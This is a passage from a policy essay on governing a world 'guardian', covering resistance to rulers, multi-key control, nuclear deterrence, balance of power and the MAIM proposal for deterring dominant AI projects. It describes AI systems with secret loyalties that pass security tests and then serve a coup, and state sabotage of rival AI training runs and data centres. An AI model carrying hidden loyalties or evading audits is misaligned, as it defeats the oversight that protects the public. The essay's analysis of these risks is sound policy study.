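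Distance from the ruler makes public oversight weaker. People take part in politics partly for honour and partly from self-interest, and both motives fade when decisions are abstract and made far away. Fang cites a review of research which found that people in larger municipalities participate less. He doubts that technology will help, because governments have more motive and money to use it for control than scattered individuals have to use it for oversight. He does not think lively local politics would be enough either, because a well-run town cannot restrain the central power. The only critics left might be a few intellectuals whom the ruler could safely ignore.

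Pauline Kleingeld, another Kant scholar, reads the warning differently. Fang reports her view that Kant objected only to forming a world state by violence, and did not think that such a state would be especially prone to despotism. The passage from 1795 gives her some support, because it describes one power outgrowing and absorbing the others. Fang replies that Kant believed most states had begun in violence and judged them by how they governed afterwards. The passage from 1793 seems to favour Fang, because it warns of despotism even when constant war, rather than a conqueror, drives states to accept a common constitution. A guardian that states created by free agreement would therefore escape Kant's objection on Kleingeld's reading, but not on Fang's.

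Fang's argument has gaps as a prediction. What holds for towns may not hold for the planet, and even in a country as large as India, about two-thirds of registered voters took part in the 2024 election, although voting every few years is a much weaker check than the constant scrutiny Kant had in mind. China has grown rich with a good deal of commercial freedom and very little freedom to criticize its rulers, so competition may produce less liberty than Kant hoped. Relying on competition is also risky, because it restrains a despot only while war remains a real danger, and war between great powers now threatens civilization.

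### Why rulers respect limits

Subjects far outnumber their rulers, yet they often submit to abuse. In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997), the political scientist Barry Weingast explains this as a failure of coordination. He models a ruler who faces two groups of citizens and can violate the rights of both, one, or neither. Each group then decides whether to resist. The violation fails, and the ruler loses power, only if both groups resist, so a group that resists alone wastes its effort.

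To illustrate the difficulty with invented numbers, suppose that a group loses 3 from a successful violation and 1 from attempting to resist. If the ruler attacks both groups, each loses 3 by submitting. Each loses only 1 if they resist together, but a group that resists alone loses 4. Each group will therefore resist if it expects the other to, and otherwise submit.

If the ruler attacks only B, group A loses nothing by standing aside and loses 1 by helping B, so it stands aside. B expects this and submits. The ruler can give A even more reason to stand aside by offering it a share of what he takes from B.

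Group A may decide differently if the game goes on for years. Suppose that a group that fails to help will get no help later, so the ruler attacks it every year from then on. Let *d* be the weight that A gives to each year relative to the year before. If A stands aside, it loses 3*d* + 3*d*² + 3*d*³ + …, or 3*d*/(1 − *d*) in total. If it helps, it loses 1 now. Helping is at least as good whenever *d* is ¼ or more, so A does not need to be especially far-sighted. A ruler who expects both groups to reason this way leaves them alone. Weingast calls such limits self-enforcing because officials respect them out of self-interest. But universal submission is also a stable outcome, and a society can remain stuck in it even though everyone except the ruler would be better off if they all resisted.

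Weingast applies the idea to England's Glorious Revolution. In the 1680s the Crown attacked the local power of the Whigs while the Tories supported it or stood aside. James II then turned on the Tories as well, and leaders of both parties joined to replace him with William of Orange. The Declaration of Rights of 1689 listed things no monarch was allowed to do. It came with no army to enforce it, but it gave both parties a common definition of a violation, so each could expect the other to react to the same act.

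A catastrophe floor might work in a similar way. If a guardian may do only a few things, everyone can see when it does something else. Under a long and vague mandate, nations would argue about whether it had broken its promise. Secrecy would reduce this advantage, since a guardian that inspects laboratories for dangerous pathogens can't publish everything it finds. Nations also differ more than Whigs and Tories did, which would give a guardian many chances to favour some at the expense of others.

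### When the ruler no longer needs people

Joint resistance usually works because rulers depend on the people who resist. Soldiers can refuse to shoot, officials can stop processing orders, and taxpayers can withhold their money. Rulers also need supporters to win power, and supporters are easier to recruit if they can act together against a leader who breaks his promises. A leader may therefore gain from accepting limits.

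A guardian whose soldiers, clerks and workers were all machines would have none of these reasons for restraint. Let *r* be the chance that joint resistance succeeds. When the ruler attacks both groups, each still loses 3 by submitting. If they resist, each loses 1, plus another 3 if resistance fails, so the expected loss is 1 + 3(1 − *r*). That is less than 3 only if *r* is more than one-third. Below that level, both groups submit even if they fully trust each other and agree on exactly what the ruler has done wrong. A clearer constitution would not solve their problem, because it is no longer one of coordination.

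Automation could bring this about long before anyone governed the world. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power in an established democracy. They describe three ways in which AI would increase the risk:

- **Loyal replacements.** A head of state or a general could replace human personnel with AI systems that obey only him, so that he no longer needed anyone's cooperation.
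- **Secret loyalties.** The leaders of an AI project could build systems that appear to serve everyone but secretly serve them. Military robots might pass every security test and then carry out a coup once the army had deployed them. Systems that help to design their successors could pass the hidden loyalty on.
- **Exclusive access.** A few insiders could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them for weapons design, hacking, persuasion and strategy until they were strong enough to take over.

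The proposed safeguards are meant to restore the need for many people's consent. AI developers would adopt rules against helping with a coup and enforce them on their own senior staff. They would audit systems for secret loyalties and share their strongest systems with several independent parties. Governments would set principles for their own use of AI, supervise the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

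These measures guard against a danger that no earlier constitution had to address, but they would be harder to apply to a single guardian than to a country. An army that buys from several suppliers can use one supplier's system to check another's. A guardian with a monopoly on the most capable AI would have to create that competition within itself and then choose not to end it. Auditors would also have to detect a loyalty that its designers had tried hard to hide, possibly with help from an AI more capable than the auditors' tools. Even so, an AI soldier that reliably refused unlawful orders would be a better safeguard than most human soldiers have been, though much would depend on who decided which orders were lawful.

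### Five keys

The simplest way to share control of a guardian is to require several parties to agree before it can use force. Suppose five key-holders, such as governments, courts or elected bodies, each have one key, and the guardian's forces cannot act without a certain number of keys. This arrangement fails if enough captured key-holders turn the forces against innocent people, or if too few key-holders consent in a real emergency.

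Suppose each of five key-holders has a 0.1 chance of being captured and a 0.1 chance of wrongly refusing in an emergency, all independent of one another. In the worst case, assumed here, all captured key-holders work for the same party. Under a rule of three, misuse requires at least three captures. There are ten ways to choose three key-holders from five, so the chance of exactly three captures is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9², or 0.81%. Adding the chances of four and five captures gives 0.86%. Paralysis requires at least three wrongful refusals, so it has the same chance. The results for the other rules are as follows.

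| Keys required | Chance of misuse | Chance of paralysis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock analysed this kind of choice in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), a founding work of the economic study of politics. They weighed the harm a decision does to people who oppose it against the time and effort needed to reach it. When a rule requires more people to agree, the harm falls, reaching zero if everyone must consent, but the time and effort rise. The best rule minimizes the sum of the two, so it depends on the kind of decision.

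With five keys, the number required to act should depend on how bad misuse is compared with paralysis. If occasions for the two are equally common, requiring three keys is best when they are equally bad, four when misuse is more than nine times as bad, and five when it is more than 729 times as bad. Someone who thinks permanent tyranny is only somewhat worse than a catastrophe the guardian fails to prevent should therefore not require unanimity. A guardian might also use different rules for different acts, such as three keys to disable a missile on its launcher and five to occupy a country.

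Buchanan and Tullock also noticed that when a decision needs everyone's consent, each person can hold out for a reward. Each person's chance of refusing therefore probably rises with the number of keys required, and the chance of paralysis under a rule requiring five keys could be well above 41%. American negotiators had a similar worry in 1946, and their Baruch Plan would have denied the great powers a veto over punishment for atomic violations. States that built an AGI together would face the same problem when choosing their voting rules.

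Even these low risks add up over time. If the chance of misuse were 0.86% each year, independent of other years, the chance over a century would be 58%. Requiring four keys would reduce that to about 4.5%, but the guardian would then fail to act in one out of twelve emergencies. Captured key-holders might also stay captured, and if the others could not replace them, the danger would grow as more were captured.

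This calculation depends most on the assumption that the key-holders are independent, which is also the easiest assumption to get wrong. If each key-holder's chance of capture stays at 0.1, but half of it comes from a single event that captures all five at once, there is a 5% chance that every key falls into the same hands. This could happen if all five took advice from the same AI model and somebody had given that model a secret loyalty. The chance of misuse is then 5.1% under a rule of three and 5.0% under a rule of five, and the second figure is 5,000 times the one in the table. Having fifty key-holders would be no safer if they all relied on the same model. Paralysis can also have a common cause, such as a forged report that persuades all five that an emergency is false.

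A designer should therefore care less about the number of keys than about what the key-holders have in common. Five governments in one alliance might offer little more protection than one. Rivals who used different equipment and distrusted one another would be harder to capture together, though they would probably also withhold approval more often.

### Rival guards

Rulers have long tried to protect themselves from coups by dividing their armed forces. The political scientist Erica De Bruin, who has studied how well this works, calls it counterbalancing in *How to Prevent Coups D'Etat*, a 2020 Hamilton College interview about her book. The ruler keeps a presidential guard, a militarized police force or a militia alongside the regular army but outside its chain of command. If the army tries to seize power, the other force may stop it.

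De Bruin (2021) explains in *6+1 Questions* that for her book she compiled data on security forces in 110 countries over fifty years from more than 2,200 sources, including government documents, news reports and the memoirs of coup participants. The data record who supervised each force, how it recruited and equipped its members, and where it was stationed, so she could tell which forces were in a position to oppose the army. She also included rulers who fell. Many earlier studies had looked mainly at rulers who divided their forces and survived, which makes it hard to know whether the division saved them.

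De Bruin found that coups against rulers with rival forces were less likely to succeed. Nearly half of all coup attempts succeed, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*. To find out why rival forces make a difference, De Bruin closely examined sixteen attempts, twelve of which failed. One possible reason is that the commanders of separate forces rarely meet, so they cannot easily plot together. Another is that members of a presidential guard expect a new regime to disband them, and fight to keep their positions. The cases gave much more support to the second explanation. Key-holders might likewise be more dependable if each had a lot to lose if the others were captured.

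Dividing the forces did not deter soldiers from attempting coups. Attempts were more likely in the year after a ruler created a new rival force, perhaps because the army resented it. The Strategy Bridge reports that new militias and intelligence services were associated with more attempts, but new presidential guards and militarized police had no statistically significant effect. It also reports that De Bruin acknowledges the cause may run the other way, since rulers who expect a coup have more reason to create a new force. Her findings concern military coups in countries with weak norms against them. They don't cover elected leaders who abolish the limits on their own power, and a world guardian is at least as likely to become a tyrant that way.

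Rival armed forces protect whoever rules. Siaka Stevens of Sierra Leone created a rival force, kept his position, and later made his country a one-party state. In Weingast's terms, a ruler who sets his forces against one another prevents the groups that might remove him from acting together. Dividing a guardian's forces would protect its leaders from their officers, but it would protect the public from those leaders only if the forces answered to different authorities.

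Forces that answer to different masters may fight each other. De Bruin found that rival forces make a coup attempt more likely to grow into a civil war, though few attempts do. In the Dominican Republic, the coup of 1963 was bloodless, but the attempt in 1965 turned into a civil war. If separate parts of a guardian each held nuclear weapons, a failed seizure of power could start the war that the guardian existed to prevent. A single arsenal with five locks would avoid that, provided the soldiers or machines guarding it could not break the locks.

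## Does a balance of power prevent catastrophe, and does it last?

A guardian whose forces answered to several rival authorities would recreate inside one organization the balance of power that already exists between states. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and none wants another to take over. A balance of power needs no founding agreement and little trust, but it has no enforcer, so it prevents catastrophe only if states restrain themselves when they are frightened.

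A state can balance against a stronger one by building up its own forces or by finding allies. For centuries, states did this mainly to prevent domination rather than to keep the peace. European coalitions, for example, fought Louis XIV and Napoleon largely to stop France from dominating the continent. A war on that scale between nuclear powers would itself be a global catastrophe, so a balance of power now has to prevent both domination and great-power war.

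### How fear can keep the peace

In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz (1981) makes the best-known argument that a balance of power can prevent catastrophe. He distinguishes two ways of discouraging an attack. Defence makes an attack hard to carry out, as France hoped the Maginot Line would. Deterrence leaves an attack possible but threatens to punish the attacker. A nuclear missile on a submarine deters because it can destroy one of the attacker's cities, even though it cannot protect the defender's own.

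The threat works only if some of the missiles would survive a surprise attack. Strategists call the surviving missiles a second-strike force, and such a force is very hard to eliminate. Suppose a country has 400 missiles, and a surprise attack has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all of them is 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 2%. On average four would survive, and each could destroy a city. If the attacker's loss from retaliation would be more than a thousand times as large as its gain from attacking, even a 0.1% chance of retaliation makes the expected loss larger than the gain.

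Retaliating after a nuclear attack saves nobody, so a calm leader might not order it. The threat can still deter because an attacker can't count on that restraint. Waltz adds that people defending their own territory usually have a stronger will than people trying to annex it. A threat made on behalf of an ally is harder to believe. Charles de Gaulle held that only a national government could make a decision that might be suicidal, and that nuclear weapons had therefore made alliances obsolete. Waltz agreed about strategic weapons. A small state that fears conquest can no longer rely on combining its army with its neighbours'. It needs its own bomb, or a protector willing to run an enormous risk for it.

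Waltz expected states with second-strike forces to behave cautiously. Britain and France blundered into the Crimean War because they thought they would win easily, whereas Kennedy and Khrushchev drew back over Cuba because they might have lost everything. Any gain large enough to be worth a war would invite retaliation. A state that can deter attack also doesn't need to conquer a buffer zone. Rivals can judge each other's strength more easily than before, too. The British battleship *Dreadnought* made older battleships obsolete in 1906, but new missiles don't make old ones obsolete, because missiles don't have to fight each other.

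Kenneth Waltz concluded that the slow spread of nuclear weapons to more countries might make the world safer. In *Nuclear myths and political realities* (1990), he called the weapons "a tremendous force for peace". The record since 1945 partly supports him. No great powers have fought a general war, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in 1969, and Indian and Pakistani troops fought in Kashmir in 1999, but all four governments kept the fighting limited. But deterrence can also protect aggressors. Russia has used nuclear threats to discourage other countries from sending troops to defend Ukraine.

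Waltz was also optimistic about what would happen if deterrence failed. *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a critical review in The National Interest, quotes his view that a "few judiciously delivered warheads" would probably bring rapid de-escalation. Nobody has tested this. Perkovich, Yoshida and Nishida (2025), in *Rethinking a Political Approach to Nuclear Abolition*, cite an estimate that 18 relatively small weapons, used mainly on military targets in Northeast Asia, could kill 2.1 million people within a few weeks. A government might stop fighting after such losses, or it might seek revenge.

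### Bears, tapes and sunlight

Waltz treats a state as if it were one careful person. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, treats it as a group of organizations with their own routines, interests and blind spots. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a book that shares its title with Waltz's paper, they debate which view better predicts how nuclear states will behave.

Sagan doubts that armed forces will reliably do what deterrence requires. Some senior American officers in the early 1950s wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it could build a large arsenal, and civilian leaders had to restrain them. Armed services also have favourite weapons, which may not be those most likely to survive an attack. Many American admirals, for example, at first preferred aircraft carriers to missile submarines. Complicated systems also fail in ways their designers did not foresee, sometimes because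 of their safety devices.

Historians have documented many failures of this kind. Three of them show how varied the causes can be.

- **Volk Field, 1962.** During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence and set off a sabotage alarm. The signal also reached Volk Field in Wisconsin, where somebody had wired the alarm incorrectly. It sent pilots running to interceptors that carried nuclear weapons. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights and stopped them before take-off. The intruder in Duluth was probably a bear.
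- **NORAD, 1979.** Screens at the American air defence headquarters showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system. Fighters took off, but officers checked the satellites and radars and found no missiles.
- **Serpukhov-15, 1983.** A new Soviet satellite system reported five missiles approaching from the United States. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, partly because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches.

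A follower of Waltz can reply that no war followed because people checked the alarms and had every reason to hope they were false. That is a fair reading of 1979, when several independent sensors contradicted the screens. The reply is less reassuring for 1983, when much depended on one man's judgement at a time of high tension. Perkovich and colleagues point to a similar danger in a conventional war. Countries use some of the same command systems and missiles for nuclear and conventional weapons, so a conventional attack could look like the start of a nuclear one.

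Some precautions against attack make accidents more dangerous. A government that fears losing its missiles may plan to fire them as soon as it detects an attack. This makes a surprise attack less attractive, but it leaves only minutes to recognize a false alarm, such as one caused by a bear or a cloud.

### How likely is nuclear war?

Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009), a post on a blog for nuclear specialists, calls the debate between Sagan and Waltz an unfair fight, because Sagan has to be right only once and Waltz every time. More exactly, the two disagree about the size of a yearly risk, and the absence of nuclear war since 1945 does little to settle it. The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, have both had nuclear weapons since 1949. If the risk had been 1% every year, the chance of getting through those 77 years without a nuclear war would still have been 46%.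 The record makes a risk above 4% a year look unlikely, but it can't distinguish 1% from 0.01%.

In 2008 Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer best known for his work in cryptography, tried to estimate the risk of nuclear war by breaking one path to it into steps. He counted about three events in fifty years, or 6% a year, that could have started a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis, and one of the three did. He then guessed that such a crisis had a 10% to 50% chance of leading to the use of a nuclear weapon, and that this use had a 10% to 50% chance of leading to full-scale war. Multiplying the low figures gives 0.06 × ⅓ × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.02% a year. The high figures give 0.5% a year.

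At those rates the chance of full-scale war over a century would be between 2% and 39%. The estimate is crude, because it uses one actual crisis and two guesses and leaves out other paths to war, such as a false alarm when there is no crisis. Even so, someone could accept Waltz's view that deterrence nearly always works and still find the risk intolerable. Even 2% a century would be a high risk for an arrangement that has to last indefinitely. *Beyond Waltz's Nuclear World* reaches the related conclusion that fear of destruction cannot be a permanent basis for order, so nuclear powers will have to build trust.

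### Arms control in 2026

Rivals can make deterrence safer by agreeing to limit their forces and letting each other verify the limits. The last such agreement between the United States and Russia, New START, limited each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. When it expired in February 2026, the two countries had no limit on those forces for the first time in decades. In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) described a reported informal deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two governments discussed a successor.

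The six months passed without a successor. In August, the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* ("How America's 'better' became the enemy of the good") that Moscow had offered to keep the old limits, that Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, and that no talks were under way. At the end of September, the Kremlin complained that talks should have begun "yesterday", according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026). In November, Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen, agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks and reaffirmed that a nuclear war "must never be fought", but their statement set no limits on weapons. *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026) reported the meeting and the statement for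 Sputnik, a Russian state outlet.

China's growing arsenal makes a new agreement harder to design. Suppose that each of three powers wants as many warheads as the other two combined, in case they join forces. If the arsenals are *a*, *b* and *c*, then *a* = *b* + *c* and *b* = *a* + *c*, which is possible only if *c* is zero. The same holds for *a* and *b*, so all three powers can be satisfied only if none has any warheads. Waltz would answer that deterrence doesn't require equal numbers, only enough missiles that some would survive an attack. He would be right, but governments that want equality or superiority will keep building anyway.

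Perkovich and colleagues recommend that rivals accept their mutual vulnerability, limit missile defences, and give up plans to destroy each other's nuclear forces in a first strike. They concede that much of this is politically unlikely today, but note that the early 1980s looked just as bleak and that within a decade the superpowers had eliminated whole categories of weapons.

### Why a change in power can cause war

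A safe balance of power can become dangerous when it shifts. Waltz noted that if a weaker state is catching up, the stronger may be tempted to attack while it still has the advantage. The two could avoid the destruction of war by making a deal, but James Fearon in 1995 and Robert Powell in 2006 explained that they may fail to reach one because the rising state can't bind itself to keep its promises once it is strong.

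A simple version of their argument has two periods, with a disputed prize worth 1 in each. A war in the first period decides who gets the prize in both. The declining state would win a war now with probability *p*₁ and a later one with probability *p*₂. War reduces the declining state's payoff by *c* and its rival's by *k*, and both states weight the later period by *d*. If the declining state attacks now, its expected payoff is *p*₁(1 + *d*) − *c*.

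If it waits, the most it can get in the first period is the whole prize. The rival can also promise it a share of the later prize, but will keep the promise only if that is better than fighting. A war in the later period would give the rival 1 − *p*₂ − *k* on average, so it will give up no more than *p*₂ + *k*. The declining state therefore attacks when

*p*₁(1 + *d*) − *c* > 1 + *d*(*p*₂ + *k*).

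Suppose *d* is 1, both costs are 0.1, and the declining state now has a 0.8 chance of winning. Attacking is worth 1.6 − 0.1 = 1.5. If its chance is about to fall to 0.2, waiting is worth at most 1 + 0.3 = 1.3, so it attacks. If its chance is about to fall only to 0.6, waiting could be worth up to 1.7, and the two states can make a deal. In this example, war breaks out whenever the chance is about to fall below 0.4, even if neither state is greedy or misinformed. An authority that could force the rising state to keep its promise would remove the problem, which is a strong argument for a single guardian.

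The model also supports Waltz. When *d* is 1 and war does each side damage worth at least half of one period's prize, the declining state never gains by attacking, however steeply its power will fall. Second-strike forces raise the damage far above that level. But a state still building its first weapons lacks this protection. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. American officials also discussed attacking China's nuclear facilities before its first test in 1964, but the United States did not attack.

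History before 1945 gives good reason to worry about shifts in power. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* lists sixteen cases in the past five hundred years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and twelve ended in war. Both cases since 1945 ended peacefully, as the model predicts if nuclear weapons made war more destructive, but two cases are very weak evidence. Choosing the cases also takes judgement, and the list may overstate the share that ended in war because those rivalries are easier to notice.

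Rough equality between great powers isn't especially peaceful either. *Dangerous balances, 1816–1989* (2002) finds that great powers of about equal strength, with nothing separating them, were the ones in danger of fighting. Waltz thought two great powers safer than several, because each knows who its rival is and neither depends much on allies. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* finds that systems with three great powers, which are historically rare, were more prone to devastating wars than systems with two or with more than three. If that pattern holds, the growth of China's arsenal is bad news, but the pattern rests on very few cases, and nuclear deterrence may have changed the odds of war.

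Making conquest harder may not prevent war by itself. Fearon also compared periods of European history in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013), and found that war seems to have been less frequent when attackers had a greater advantage. Defenders had the advantage between 1648 and 1789, yet wars were more common then than in the 19th century. Perhaps rulers started wars more readily when they risked losing only a province, in which case fear of a terrible loss may prevent war better than strong defenses do.

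That fear could fade. Craig describes strategists who believe that better intelligence, weapons and missile defences could let the United States fight and win a limited nuclear war. If one state came close to being able to disarm its rivals, those rivals would expect a steep fall in power and face the choice in the model. The same fear motivates MAIM, a proposal that states threaten sabotage to deter one another from seeking dominance through AI.

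### Two thousand years of failed balancing

Waltz also claimed that balances restore themselves. He argued that states unite against any power that threatens to dominate them, so "hegemony leads to balance", and that this has happened for as long as anyone can tell. Most of the evidence came from modern Europe, where successive coalitions stopped would-be conquerors.

Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007), in *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, present eight case studies covering more than two thousand years. A companion book, Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), *The Balance of Power in World History*, covers the Middle East under Assyria, the Greek city-states and Persia, the rise of Rome (in two chapters), ancient India, ancient China, the Americas from 1400 to 1800, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. The researchers counted a system as mainly hierarchical if one state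 dominated most of it militarily and politically. They looked at whether states tried to balance as well as whether they succeeded, because the outcomes alone would have refuted the theory immediately.

In case after case, one power came to dominate. Assyria overcame its neighbours, Rome overcame the kingdoms of the eastern Mediterranean, and by 221 BC Qin had conquered its six main rivals in China. Wohlforth and colleagues treat all eight cases as counterexamples to the theory. Eight cases are more than enough to disprove a universal law, but too few to show how often balances fail in general. *The Balance of Power in the Balance* (Nexon, 2009) reviewed four books on the subject and also concluded that balance is not the normal condition of international relations, though a weaker version of the theory might survive.

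Balancing fails partly because every state benefits from stopping a conqueror but would rather leave the effort to others. A distant state can leave the fighting to those on the conqueror's border. A weak one may do better by submitting early, or by joining the conqueror and sharing the spoils. States may also disagree about which rival is the greatest threat, so those that unite against one sometimes help a worse one rise. A clever conqueror encourages this behavior by offering separate deals and bribing officials in rival states. A threatened state could copy the conqueror's best reforms, but those reforms usually hurt powerful people at home, who resist them.

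Some of these difficulties also existed in Europe, so they can't fully explain why its balance lasted. Wohlforth and colleagues also emphasize that domination is likely when the leading state can govern the lands it conquers well enough to draw strength from them, and when no new powers enter from outside. In Europe, Russia and later the United States joined in from the edges against conquerors at the centre.

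The whole world has no such edge, so barring a colony in space, no new power can arrive to rescue a failing balance. Nuclear weapons have so far made up for this, because no state can absorb a rival that would destroy its cities first. The present balance depends much more on submarines and missiles than on any tendency of states to unite. If someone gained a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate the world, history gives little reason to expect other states to unite against them in time. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States spent two decades far ahead of every other state without facing a serious military alliance against it. That may have been fairly ordinary, though Waltz called it "unnatural".

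Domination can be peaceful and long-lasting. The Ming dynasty had recognized supremacy over Korea and Vietnam, and in his chapter on East Asia, the political scientist David Kang attributes the stability of that order to trade and shared ideas as well as Chinese strength. This makes a stable guardian more plausible, though a guardian that had to take away other states' nuclear weapons would demand much more of them than tribute.

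### What threats cannot prevent

Deterrence cannot stop the apocalyptic residual, the few people who would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it. Leaders who expect to lose everything can become almost as indifferent to punishment. During the Cuban missile crisis, Fidel Castro wrote to Khrushchev urging a nuclear strike on the United States if the Americans invaded Cuba, although Cuba would hardly have survived the war. The letter appalled Khrushchev, who had more to lose.

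Threats also do little to prevent accidents. Fear of government punishment for carelessness may make laboratories more careful, but it can't deter mistakes that people don't know they are making. It can even make things worse if it leads people to hide a leak or a faulty alarm.

Retaliation also requires knowing whom to punish, and a pathogen may not leave a visible trail as a missile does. After somebody mailed anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists in 2001, the FBI spent years investigating the wrong man. It did not publicly identify its main suspect, a scientist at an army laboratory, until 2008, after he had killed himself. The expected punishment for an attack is the full punishment multiplied by the chance of identifying the attacker. Nuclear retaliation is so terrible that even a small chance of being identified might deter a government. But a victim that is unsure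 who attacked may hesitate to retaliate, or may retaliate against the wrong country. A third party might also stage an attack to start a war between two others.

A balance of power therefore does not reduce most of the danger from individuals. Rivals sometimes share intelligence about terrorists, but none can force a careless state to police its own territory. Rivalry may also give states a reason to keep dangerous research secret from the people best able to notice a mistake.

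### Whose freedom does it protect?

The idea of a balance of power is closely connected with liberty. Andersen's *Genealogy of the Balance of Power* traces it to England, where it grew out of a republican tradition in domestic politics. In *Realism and the balance of power*, the political scientist Deborah Boucoyannis (2008) defends her argument that the balance of power is a liberal idea, and reserves the name "realism" for theories that expect one state to dominate.

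A constitution divides power over the same people, so a court can protect a citizen from a president. In a balance of power, each state rules its own people, and China's army does nothing to protect Americans from their government. The balance mainly protects governments from each other, and it may not protect the weak ones. Between 1772 and 1795, Russia, Prussia and Austria preserved the balance among themselves by dividing up all of Poland, each taking a share so that the others would not gain an advantage.

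Craig reports that Daniel Deudney counts killing by governments, alongside war, as a threat to human survival. The governments of Stalin and Mao caused the deaths of tens of millions of their own people while rival powers existed. Nuclear weapons have made it even less likely that other states will intervene to protect such victims. When Soviet tanks crushed the Hungarian uprising in 1956, the United States stayed out, partly because it feared a larger war.

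Nuclear deterrence may also weaken the check that Kant relied on, a ruler's need for prosperous subjects who can pay for an army. Waltz praised nuclear weapons for providing security at a reasonable cost, but despots benefit from that too. North Korea's government has secured itself against invasion while keeping its people poor and almost entirely without political freedom.

A divided world gives people somewhere to go, which is its greatest advantage over a captured guardian. About three million people left East Germany before its government built the Berlin Wall in 1961, and those who stayed could still compare their lives with their relatives' lives in the West.

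Even so, a balance of power does not free people from domination. A handful of leaders could now kill hundreds of millions of people within an hour. An American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone's consent, and most of the people who might die cannot vote in American elections.

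## Could rival states deter one another from building a dominant AI?

Nuclear weapons protect a state only while its rivals cannot disarm it. An AI far better than people at science and engineering might find a way to disarm a nuclear state, and its owner could then become the world's single guardian without anyone's consent. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that other states can prevent this by threatening to sabotage the project before it succeeds. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI.

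### Why a rival's project would look like a threat

*Superintelligence Strategy* defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. According to the paper, the most likely route to it is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors with no people involved. Its example is an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, copied 10,000 times. Even if the copies made progress only ten times as fast as before, they would do a decade's work in a year, and a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace.

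A government would have reason to fear a rival's project to build a dominant AI whether the project succeeded or failed. If it succeeded, the rival might learn to track every missile submarine or shoot down every missile, and so escape retaliation. If its builders lost control of the AI, the AI might kill people everywhere. Promises of good behaviour would not reassure other governments much. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) observes that Russia would not be reassured if America said a superintelligence was only for peaceful purposes.

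In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (April 2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that superintelligence would bring domination. They point out that China was then only about six months behind the United States, that its spies could probably steal American models, and that states might protect their nuclear forces well enough to keep deterring attack. A commenter on the essay grants that a small gap in capability would give nobody much reason to attack. But if AI were recursively improving itself, a small gap in time could become a large gap in capability. Neither side can settle this in advance, and a government might act on the fear of such a gap even if that fear is mistaken.

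### From spying to missiles

Under MAIM, a state would escalate in steps, beginning by spying on a rival's AI developers. It might then secretly steal a model or spoil a training run so that the finished system performs poorly. After that, it would move to open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them, then to physical strikes on the same targets, and finally to threats against things unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors think that physical strikes will probably be unnecessary.

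They also think MAIM already describes the current situation, because the largest data centres are hard to hide or defend. Burying one would take three to five times as long as building it above ground, raise the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars, and give rivals years to interfere with construction.

This vulnerability makes the threat work, so Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to preserve it. Their model is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the superpowers limited their defences so that each could still retaliate. Governments would agree not to fortify their AI projects, and would tell one another how they would respond at each stage of escalation. They would put large data centres far from cities and let rivals check which sites were running ordinary consumer services, perhaps using an AI inspector that could read secret code and report only whether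 it broke the rules. Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the standoff to last for decades. They hope it will give states more time and a reason to accept better verification.

Five things must be true for the threat to deter anyone. Most of them come from a checklist that David Abecassis set out in *Refining MAIM* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, April 2025).

- States can see a rival's progress early enough to act.
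- Everyone knows roughly what would provoke an attack, and nobody can reach dominance without doing it.
- Sabotage stops the project, and can stop it again if the rival rebuilds.
- An attack on a project does not grow into a war.
- A state that holds back can expect its rivals to hold back too and leave it alone.

### Where is the line?

Hendrycks's example of a red line is thousands of AI systems conducting fully automated AI research. Abecassis objects that this leaves almost no margin for error, since some people expect such research to accelerate too quickly for anyone to identify it and respond. A state could also approach the line in small steps. AI's share of research rises gradually, and a model that is better at ordinary programming is usually better at AI research, so no single step would obviously justify an attack.

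Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, by most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, and that deterrence does not need an exact line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has tested the threshold. Laws also use vague words such as "reasonable" and still affect how people behave.

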